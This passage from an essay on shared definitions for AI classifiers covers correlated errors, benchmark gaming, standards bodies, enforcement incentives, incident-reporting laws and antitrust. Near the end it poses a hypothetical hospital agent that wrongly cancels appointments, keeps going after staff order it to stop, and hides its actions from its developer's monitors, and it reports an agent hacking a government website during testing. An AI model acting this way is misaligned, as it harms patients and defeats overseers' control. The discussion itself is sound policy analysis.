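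Nobody has shown that pedestrian detectors are this similar. But if they are, a common definition could reduce joint misses while making the remaining errors more alike. Suppose clearer labels cut each detector's misses from 5% to 2%. Even with identical errors, both would then miss the same person only 2% of the time, down from 2.9%. Salako and Strigini describe this trade-off for software in general, where correcting a specification makes each version more reliable but may make the versions more likely to fail together. If the detectors had been independent before the change, it would have raised joint misses from 0.25% to as much as 2%.

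Adding models is often a poor remedy for correlated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated that nine models from seven families gave only about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model was right 90.5% of the time, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. Results are somewhat better for computer programs. Campos (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that voting among three AI-written programs gave 43% of the improvement expected from independent failures.

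Some of this correlation may arise only because certain questions are hard. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) adjusted for question difficulty in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, much of the excess agreement between models disappeared, and some of it reversed. They also showed that this adjustment can hide real similarity, because a question that a group of similar models all get wrong will look hard. The man with the bicycle is in equal danger whether both cars fail to detect him because he is hard to see or because their makers used the same labels. But if the cause is that he is hard to see, letting each vendor keep its own definition will not help him.

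Researchers call widespread reliance on the same algorithm *algorithmic monoculture*. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) model it formally in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order, using either their own judgement or a more accurate ranking that both can buy. If both buy the ranking, the second firm hires the highest-ranked candidate left after the first firm's choice. Independent judgement might have found someone the ranking underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that each firm can be better off buying the ranking whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither bought it.

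This result depends on the firms competing for the same candidates, and cars do not compete for pedestrians. Even for hiring, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related model and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

The argument about exclusion applies better here. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all the firms used one ranking, 75% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm picked a language model at random, about 20% got none, compared with 0.3% if every firm had ranked applicants at random. Some of that 20% were probably unsuited to the job, so 0.3% is not a target. Still, if one system misjudges a job applicant or a suicidal chatbot user, that person has a better chance with a second system that differs from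 the first.

### A definition that outlasted its replacement

An early definition can become hard to change, because vendors label data with it, regulators write tests around it, and customers compare new results with old ones. The American foot shows how long a replacement can take. From 1893 the foot was exactly 1200/3937 of a metre, according to Wisconsin Geospatial News (2022). In 1959 the United States adopted a foot of exactly 0.3048 metres to agree with other countries, but let its geodetic survey keep the old one, renamed the "US survey foot", until the next readjustment of the national survey network. The readjustment came in 1986, but surveyors in 40 jurisdictions chose to keep the old foot, according to The American Surveyor's *U.S. survey foot = 12/39.37 meter* (2023). The government withdrew it only at the end of 2022, 63 years after adopting its replacement.

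The US survey foot and the international foot differ by two parts in a million. That is negligible across a building plot, but it shifts a coordinate of 10 million feet by 20 feet. The official notice in the Federal Register (2020) quotes a surveyor whose road appeared 12 feet too far north and 45 feet too far east on an aerial image. Still, 21 of the 64 people who gave the government an opinion wanted to keep the survey foot. Several organisations were reluctant to describe their errors because they feared liability, so the full cost is unknown.

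The case also supports common definitions, because using only one foot, old or new, would have prevented the errors. Private definitions can also become hard to change, since a vendor with millions of labelled images has its own reasons not to relabel them. The particular danger of a common definition is that its faults may be harder to notice, because no competitor is left using a better one.

Regular revision helps only if the revisers are willing to change the definition itself. The US government's measure of hospital sepsis care had reached version 5.18a by May 2026, according to Quality Reporting Center's *SEP-1 Webinar* (2026). Yet EB Medicine, a publisher for emergency doctors, says the measure still uses the pre-2016 criteria. Some doctors prefer those criteria, so the revisers may have kept them deliberately.

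### Tuning to the published cases

If regulators publish the reference cases, a vendor can train its classifier on them. The classifier may then correctly label every published photograph of a man pushing a bicycle but fail on new ones. Repeated testing can inflate a score even without such training. Suppose a vendor has 20 candidate releases, each of which is right 90% of the time, and tests them all on 1,000 published cases. If their errors are unrelated, luck alone will give the best of them a score of about 92%. In 2025 Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on a popular chatbot leaderboard before it released Llama 4.

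A product can also behave differently during a test. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could recognise an official emissions test and reduce emissions during it. Researchers had exposed the problem by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads.

Keeping test cases hidden prevents vendors from training on them directly, and using fresh cases limits what vendors can learn from repeated attempts. A tester could draw new cases each year, keep a few old ones secret so that results stay comparable over time, and publish the rest after use. Critics could then check the published cases for bad labels. People or independent records should supply the labels. When Kim and colleagues used a language model's answers as the key, this method overrated less accurate models because it counted their wrong answers as correct whenever the model supplying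 the key had made the same mistake.

Even an honest vendor's faulty program can pass a test with too few cases. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, all 48 AI-written programs passed the same 200 random cases, but 21 of them failed at least one of the million cases run later. A program that fails on 400 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random ones. Keeping the test cases secret doesn't change this, so the tester needs more cases, or cases chosen for difficulty.

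### Where communities disagree

Pluralists object that some words have no single correct definition, so a shared one imposes one community's answer on the rest. For example, EU data protection law lets each member state set the age, between 13 and 16, at which a child can consent to an online service's use of their data. A 14-year-old can therefore consent in Belgium but not in Germany. Similarly, Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany but generally lawful in the United States.

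The objection has little force where people agree about the state and disagree at most about what to do next:

| Predicate | What varies between places | What vendors could share |
|---|---|---|
| Solid object ahead | Almost nothing | The whole definition |
| Person in the vehicle's path | A few edge cases, such as the man with the bicycle | A broad definition that includes the edge cases |
| Child | The age limit, but not the person's date of birth | The age estimate, with a limit set by local law |
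| Consent | Who can give it and what counts as giving it | The facts that local law asks about |
| Harmful text | Which harms count and how they weigh against free speech | A narrow core |

Leaving the definition to vendors does not give communities a say either. If OpenAI and Mistral each apply their own definition of hate worldwide, a website in Kenya can choose between an American company's definition and a French one's. A pluralist should therefore want local definitions that vendors have to apply, which requires more coordination than exists now.

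### Partial agreements

Vendors could share something less than a complete definition. Three such arrangements answer different objections:

| Arrangement | Common-mode failure | Lock-in | Gaming | Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tests, private classifiers | Reduced | Reduced if the cases change | Answered only by hidden or fresh cases | Stands, unless each country has its own answer key |
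| Published mappings between taxonomies | Mostly answered | Mostly answered | Stands | Mostly answered |
| A common minimum that vendors may exceed | Reduced | Stands for the minimum | Stands | Answered where the minimum is acceptable everywhere |

Shared tests leave vendors free to use different sensors, data and networks, but they make the remaining errors more alike. Suppose two detectors each miss 5% of people, independently, and a shared test covers 80% of the kinds of people they encounter. If both vendors fix every fault the test reveals, each detector will miss 1% of people, all of kinds the test left out, and both will miss the same person 0.05% of the time. That is five times the rate expected if their errors were still independent, but a fifth of the original 0.25%.

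Published mappings let each party keep its own classes, as ASAM recommends for road data. INHOPE, a network of hotlines for reporting child sexual abuse material, has built a common schema for such mappings. Countries define this material differently, so a hotline in one country may be unable to use another's labels. According to INHOPE's *Global Standard Project*, experts from police forces, hotlines, charities and technology companies spent nine months on the first version, which INHOPE launched in March 2023. Analysts use the schema's common terms to record what an image shows. INHOPE's *The future of the Universal Classification Schema* sets out a plan to map these labels to each country's law, so that software can assess whether the image is illegal there.

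The schema can also change. INHOPE's *Launching Version 3 of the Universal Classification Schema* announced a third version in June 2025. But a mapping states only what a label means and doesn't show whether a classifier applies it correctly. An error in a shared mapping would also affect everyone who uses it, as the satellite codes did.

There is also a common minimum for the same material. INTERPOL's *Blocking and categorizing content* sets out its Baseline criteria, which require three independent reviewers to confirm that an image shows serious sexual abuse of a real child who appears prepubescent. INTERPOL says such material is illegal in all 196 of its member countries. Companies receive digital signatures of the confirmed images, so they share the reviewers' verdicts and do not need to train a classifier to recognise those files.

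The agreement is possible because the criteria are narrow. They leave out most older teenagers, whose protection depends on uneven national laws. Only 138 of 196 countries have sufficient legislation by the criteria in a submission published by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Even the minimum has two wordings. INHOPE's *What is Baseline?* describes a child who appears to be under 13, which differs from "prepubescent" because some 12-year-olds have reached puberty.

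A minimum definition works best when going beyond it does little harm. Carmakers could agree that anyone on foot, in a wheelchair or pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian, and a vendor that added scooter riders would mostly cause unnecessary stops. A moderation service that went beyond a minimum definition of hate would remove lawful speech, so countries would also have to agree on how far it may go.

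## Who could set the definitions, and with what authority

Even an agreement on minimum definitions needs someone to write it and a reason for vendors to follow it. How much authority the writer needs depends on why the vendors disagree.

### A disagreement that a committee can settle

Suppose vendor A labels the man pushing his bicycle as a pedestrian and vendor B labels him as a cyclist. Both would gain from using one definition, because they could share test scenes and customers could compare their results. But a vendor that changes its definition has to relabel its data. Let agreement be worth 2 units to each vendor, and keeping its own definition 1 unit. A's payoff comes first in each cell:

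| | B uses A's definition | B uses its own |
|---|---|---|
| A uses its own | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| A uses B's definition | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Game theorists call this a *battle of the sexes*. Agreement on either definition is an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither vendor can gain by switching alone. If both use A's definition, B's payoff would fall from 2 to 1 if it went back to its own.

The vendors must choose between two such agreements. If they had to choose without talking, they could end up in a third equilibrium, in which each keeps its own definition three-quarters of the time. They would then agree only three times in eight, and each would average 1.5 units. A committee that picked a definition by vote or coin toss would leave the losing vendor with 2 units, so that vendor has a reason to accept the result and the committee needs no power to punish anyone.

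### A disagreement that needs an enforcer

Now suppose a regulator publishes the number of incidents with pedestrians that each vendor reports. Each vendor's cars have 100 a year, of which 30 involve people pushing bicycles. A vendor that moves those people into another class reports 70 incidents and looks safer than a rival that reports 100. Both vendors have promised to use the broad definition, but each can quietly apply the narrow one:

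| | B applies the broad definition | B applies the narrow one |
|---|---|---|
| A applies the broad definition | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A applies the narrow one | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A gains 1 unit by applying the narrow definition whatever B does, and the same is true of B. They therefore end up with 2 units each when they could have had 3. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, and a committee cannot solve it just by writing down the broad definition.

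An enforcer can. If an auditor catches a cheating vendor with probability q and fines it F, honesty pays when

qF > 1

If an auditor catches one cheat in five, the fine must be more than five times the gain from cheating to deter it. An auditor who can read the labelling rules and watch the recordings will catch more, so access to data can make up for small fines.

Rivals who compete for years might also hold each other to the shared definition. If A cheats by switching to the narrow definition, B can do the same, and A then earns 2 a year instead of 3. A gains 1 unit this year but loses 1 in every later year. If A values each year at a fraction δ of the year before, the later losses are worth δ/(1 − δ) today, so A benefits from cheating only when δ is below one half. Most companies value the future more than that. But B has to notice the cheating first, and it cannot see A's labelling rules.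 It might also mistake a real improvement in A's safety for a change of definition.

A committee of vendors could make matters worse. If nobody outside the industry noticed that a definition had narrowed, both vendors might earn more from the narrow one, and the committee would adopt it unanimously. The people left out would need seats on the committee or a regulator to act for them. The crash and school-bus investigations showed only weak evidence that vendors narrow their definitions on purpose, so the second game describes a temptation rather than an established practice.

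### The candidates compared

| Candidate | Authority over vendors | Speed | Expertise | Whom it represents | Access to vendors' data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislatures and regulators | Can compel and fine | Years | Uneven | The public, through elections | Can demand it |
| ISO and IEC | None, unless a law or contract requires the standard | About three years | Strong | National standards bodies, often through industry experts | None |
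| CEN and CENELEC | Indirect, through EU law | Three years or more for AI | Strong | 34 national standards bodies | None |
| Industry consortia | Over members, by contract | Months to years | Strong | Their members | Whatever members offer |
| Makers of datasets and benchmarks | None, though developers may depend on their scores | Months | Strong in one field | Usually only themselves | Their own data and vendors' answers to their tests |
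| A leading vendor | None over rivals | Immediate | Strong | Itself and its customers | Its own data |

Only a legislature, or a regulator acting under its laws, can compel an unwilling vendor. But legislation is slow, and a definition of a fast-changing product could be out of date before it applied. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, and the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) shows publication in 2024, amendment in 2026 and full effect in 2028.

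ISO, IEC and their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, have the experts to write shared definitions but cannot make anyone use them. An ISO standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. This procedure suits the first game well because it produces one text that most countries can accept. The text becomes binding only when a law, a regulator or a customer requires it. The medical regulators' forum avoids this problem by having the regulators themselves agree on a text, which each can then put into its own rules.

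Consortia can move faster because their members choose to join. Contracts can supply some enforcement, and insurers could supply more. Armilla AI, which works in AI insurance, says that AI systems become easier to insure when assessors can check them against credible, shared criteria. An insurer that charged more to cover a vendor with a narrow definition would in effect impose the fine F, but it would still need to find out which definition the vendor actually uses.

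Unlike the others, makers of datasets and benchmarks have a stock of labelled cases. MLCommons' list of hazards, for example, comes with test prompts and a way to judge the answers. These makers can also influence definitions by accident. The organisers of the nuScenes challenge dropped wheelchair users from its detection categories, though they had no mandate to decide whom cars should detect.

A leading vendor can publish a definition at any time, but its rivals need a reason to adopt it. Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels in 2023 to grade how dangerous a model's capabilities are. OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published their own schemes, with different names and boundaries. Each company preferred its own definition, and the three had no committee to choose among them.

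### Europe's late standards

In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act. A company that follows a *harmonised standard* gets a *presumption of conformity*, meaning authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission checks each standard against the Act before listing it in the EU's Official Journal. This gives a private committee's text much of the force of law, although companies may still prove compliance in other ways.

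Euronews (2025) reported that the standards, due in August 2025, would arrive in 2026, and that the Commission might use temporary alternatives. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

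Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, attributes the delay to the scale of the work and to heated debates among hundreds of experts over working methods, participation rules and governance. The delay also affected the law. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the EU postponed the main deadline for high-risk AI systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027.

The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, reached the Official Journal in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). It covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its work, such as who approves a dataset and how staff record changes. The Act classes software that monitors exams for cheating as high-risk. Two vendors of such software could both follow EN 18286 and still flag different students, because a quality management standard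 does not define what cheating looks like on camera.

CEN and CENELEC are preparing a report on key terms. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes the report as informative, with no requirements or presumption of conformity. Vendors may use the same words in their paperwork without changing their classifiers.

### ISO/IEC's committee on AI

ISO and IEC set up their joint committee on AI, SC 42, in 2017. Its best-known documents are ISO/IEC 22989, a vocabulary that defines "ground truth", and ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation. Both concern AI systems and the companies that build them. SC 42 leaves the definitions of "pedestrian" and "child" to others, which is sensible because its members specialise in AI.

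Other committees have filled some of the gaps. ISO's vehicle experts wrote the sensor interface, which defines types of road user, and a joint committee on security and privacy wrote the standard on age assurance. Nobody has written a standard definition of "at risk of suicide". Clinicians would be the natural choice to write one, but so far they have advised individual companies and benchmark developers.

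### Appia and the other industry bodies

On 17 June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced the Appia Foundation. Its 13 initial members were:

- the AI developers Google, Microsoft and OpenAI;
- the chip designer Arm, the telecoms company Ericsson and the payments company Mastercard;
- the industrial companies Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric and Siemens;
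- Armilla AI, Naaia and Nemko, which work in AI insurance, compliance and certification.

Anthropic, Meta and xAI were not on the list, and neither was any carmaker, consumer group or charity.

Appia plans open specifications in two layers, one for requirements and guidance and the other to make assessment possible. The plan includes testing criteria, evaluation guidelines and types of component. Appia launched with a white paper, and the specifications were still to come. Nemko Digital says members write the specifications in working groups open to every member.

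OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the goal as a "shared technical language" that would let institutions in different countries trust each other's work. Whether that language will describe states of the world depends on the testing criteria. A criterion such as "The system identifies at least 95% of the 15-year-olds in a reference set" would describe a world state, whereas "The vendor documents how it protects minors" would only cover paperwork.

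The difference matters because Appia plans to reuse evidence. If a model's developer shows that it meets a module, companies that build on the model can rely on that evidence without repeating the assessment. Suppose a developer in a country with an age limit of 16 passes a module on protecting minors, and a homework app in another country relies on the result. The app's 17-year-old users would have no protection despite the certificate, unless the module recorded which age the assessor had tested.

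Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum has published taxonomies of safety evaluations, and its members have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. This work comes closer to defining world states than a management standard does, because companies that exchange warnings need to mean roughly the same thing by "dangerous capability". But the forum mainly classifies model capabilities and how to test them, not the people who interact with a model.

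### An American centre and a declaration in Paris

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is a plausible keeper of reference cases for two reasons. It tests advanced models with their developers' cooperation, and NIST will grade models with data it does not share, on a platform described in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

The centre's independence is in doubt, however. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader, its staff were reporting to the White House, and it had stopped publishing its research. Later that month the centre asked for public comment on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), so it has not stopped publishing entirely. "Uplift" is the extra ability that a system gives its user, for example to build a weapon.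 Again, this is more a property of the model than a state the model has to recognise.

The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026, but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September, so outsiders could not apply or criticise any definitions it contained. In late September, AI executives signed an accord to police themselves, which Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) describes as "morally binding". A moral obligation may be enough in the first game, where nobody gains by breaking the agreement, but in the second a vendor gives up 1 unit a year to honour it.

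In November several governments and companies signed a declaration known as the Paris Call. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they committed to a common framework for evaluating advanced models, supported by common technical standards, and to publishing non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They also recognised the value of aligning how they classify incidents. The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, whereas Stanciuc (2026) counted six countries and ten companies in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

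The signatories set no common risk limits, so two of them could report results in the same format and still disagree about which result should stop a release. Stanciuc also notes that the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

### One event under three definitions

Legislators have come closest to defining world states in laws that require vendors to report accidents. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident", and California's SB 53, a 2025 law, defines a "critical safety incident". The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a definition of "AI incident" in 2024. Two researchers from the Digital Safety Research Institute helped draft it, drawing on their work on a public database of incidents. The institute says shared definitions help countries work together while leaving each some freedom over scope.

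| | OECD: AI incident | EU: serious incident | California: critical safety incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Nobody | Providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models | Developers of frontier models |
| Harm to people | Any harm to health | Death or serious harm to health | Death or injury from loss of control of a model, or from theft of or tampering with its weights; certain catastrophes |
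| Critical infrastructure | Any disruption | Serious and irreversible disruption | Only through the other categories |
| Rights | Violations of human rights and of several kinds of legal protection | Breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights | Not covered |
| Property | Any harm | Serious harm | Certain catastrophes with damage above $1 billion |
| Near misses | A separate term, "AI hazard" | Not covered | A model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe |

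California defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

Suppose a hospital uses an agent built on a frontier model to manage appointments. To clear a backlog, the agent cancels 200 appointments that it rates as routine, including one for a patient with an infected wound. The infection spreads before a nurse notices the mistake, and the patient spends a week in hospital.

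Under the OECD's definition, this is an AI incident because the use of an AI system indirectly harmed someone's health. It is probably a serious incident in the EU, where medical device law already treats a hospital stay as a serious outcome. It is less clear whether anyone has to report it. The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that sort emergency patients but may not cover an appointment system, in which case the duty to report might fall only on the developer of the underlying model. It is not a critical safety incident in California, because nobody lost control of the agent, which had permission to cancel appointments and used it badly.

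Small changes to the story alter the answers:

| Version of the event | OECD | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misjudges and a patient goes to hospital | Incident | Probably | No |
| A nurse restores every appointment in time | Hazard | No | No |
| Staff order the agent to stop, it carries on, and a patient goes to hospital | Incident | Probably | Probably, if ignoring the order is "loss of control" |
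| The agent hides its actions from its developer's monitors, and nobody is hurt | Hazard | No | Only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe |

The first event might count only in the EU and the last only in California, so California's definition is not just a stricter version of the EU's. Adding the two jurisdictions' reports together would not give a meaningful total.

According to Euronews, OpenAI revealed in September 2026 that one of its agents had hacked into an Australian government website during testing. California's category for loss of control would not cover this event if nobody was injured, however badly control had failed. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

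Most of these definitions start from harm, as the US crash-reporting order does, so hospitals and courts can help establish the facts. California's category for deception depends instead on what the developer notices. A developer with weaker detection would report fewer incidents and so have a better record, just as a car that failed to detect some school buses would log fewer of the ones it passed. An enforcer would therefore have to test the developer's monitors as well as count its reports.

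### Value choices in technical committees

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that standards bodies would do much of the real rule-making under the Act. These are private organisations, and most charities, unlike companies, cannot afford to take part in them. The European Parliament can object to a harmonised standard, but the Commission decides how to respond. In a 2024 article, Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell also doubted that standards designed for product safety can settle questions about fundamental rights.

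Later evidence supports the worry about participation. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the members it could identify on the European AI committee came from companies or consultancies, and 9% from civil society. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, took up a complaint about the mix of experts on the committee and the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC. In November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

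Defenders of the committees can reply that a legislature could make the value choices itself and delegate only the measurement. It could define a child as anyone under 16, for example, and leave a committee to work out how to test an age estimator. This works when the value choices can be separated from the measurement, but often they can't. The pain limits for industrial robots look like measurements but depend on a value judgement.

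A second reply is that otherwise one company usually decides internally, with even less outside influence. That is true today, but it is a reason to improve the committees rather than leave them as they are. The EU has made some room for other voices through an Advisory Forum set up under the AI Act. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the forum elected two co-chairs, one from a civil-society organisation and the other from a Portuguese AI company. The forum advises but does not vote on standards.

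### Rules that people have to buy

Standards bodies sell their documents, often for more than 100 Swiss francs each. A cyclists' group that wanted to check how several standards classify its members could spend its whole budget buying the documents.

Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, most of them about toys. The Commission refused, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them. ISO and IEC later sued the Commission over access to standards that contain their material.

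The standards bodies reply that sales help pay for their work. If everyone could read the standards for free, governments or members would have to replace that income, and a body that depended on large companies for funding might become less independent. Appia promises public specifications, so readers would not have to pay, but it relies on its members instead.

Free text would also solve only part of the problem, because a written definition does not show how a vendor's network applies it. Few outsiders can check a claim about a vendor's product with the vendor's own data. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies choose. This is slightly overstated, because Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself.

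### When agreement becomes collusion

A shared definition is an agreement between rivals, which competition law restricts, but the law usually permits standards. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standard will normally not restrict competition if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, companies remain free not to comply, and access to the standard is on fair terms. Working groups open only to members, such as Appia's, would meet the first condition more easily if joining were cheap.

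Rivals can misuse a safety standard without changing its text. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a boiler code that covers devices that cut off the fuel when the water runs low. Hydrolevel began selling one with a time delay. An executive of its main competitor, who was vice-chairman of the relevant subcommittee, helped draft a question about whether such a delay met the code. The subcommittee's chairman wrote a reply suggesting that it was unsafe, and the competitor's sales staff used the reply against Hydrolevel. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held the society liable. A body that drafts and interprets a shared definition of "pedestrian" would therefore need conflict-of-interest rules for both tasks.

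Carmakers have also colluded over how much to exceed a legal minimum. In 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had used technical meetings to agree on the size of the tanks for AdBlue, a liquid that helps clean diesel exhaust, and so avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million, and spared Daimler because it had revealed the cartel.

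Vendors would face much less antitrust risk if they agreed on a minimum definition of "pedestrian" than if they agreed that nobody would go beyond it. They would also have to be careful about exchanging recordings, which can reveal a rival's plans and weaknesses. An independent tester could collect the recordings, run every vendor's classifier on them, and publish only the scores and the disputed cases.
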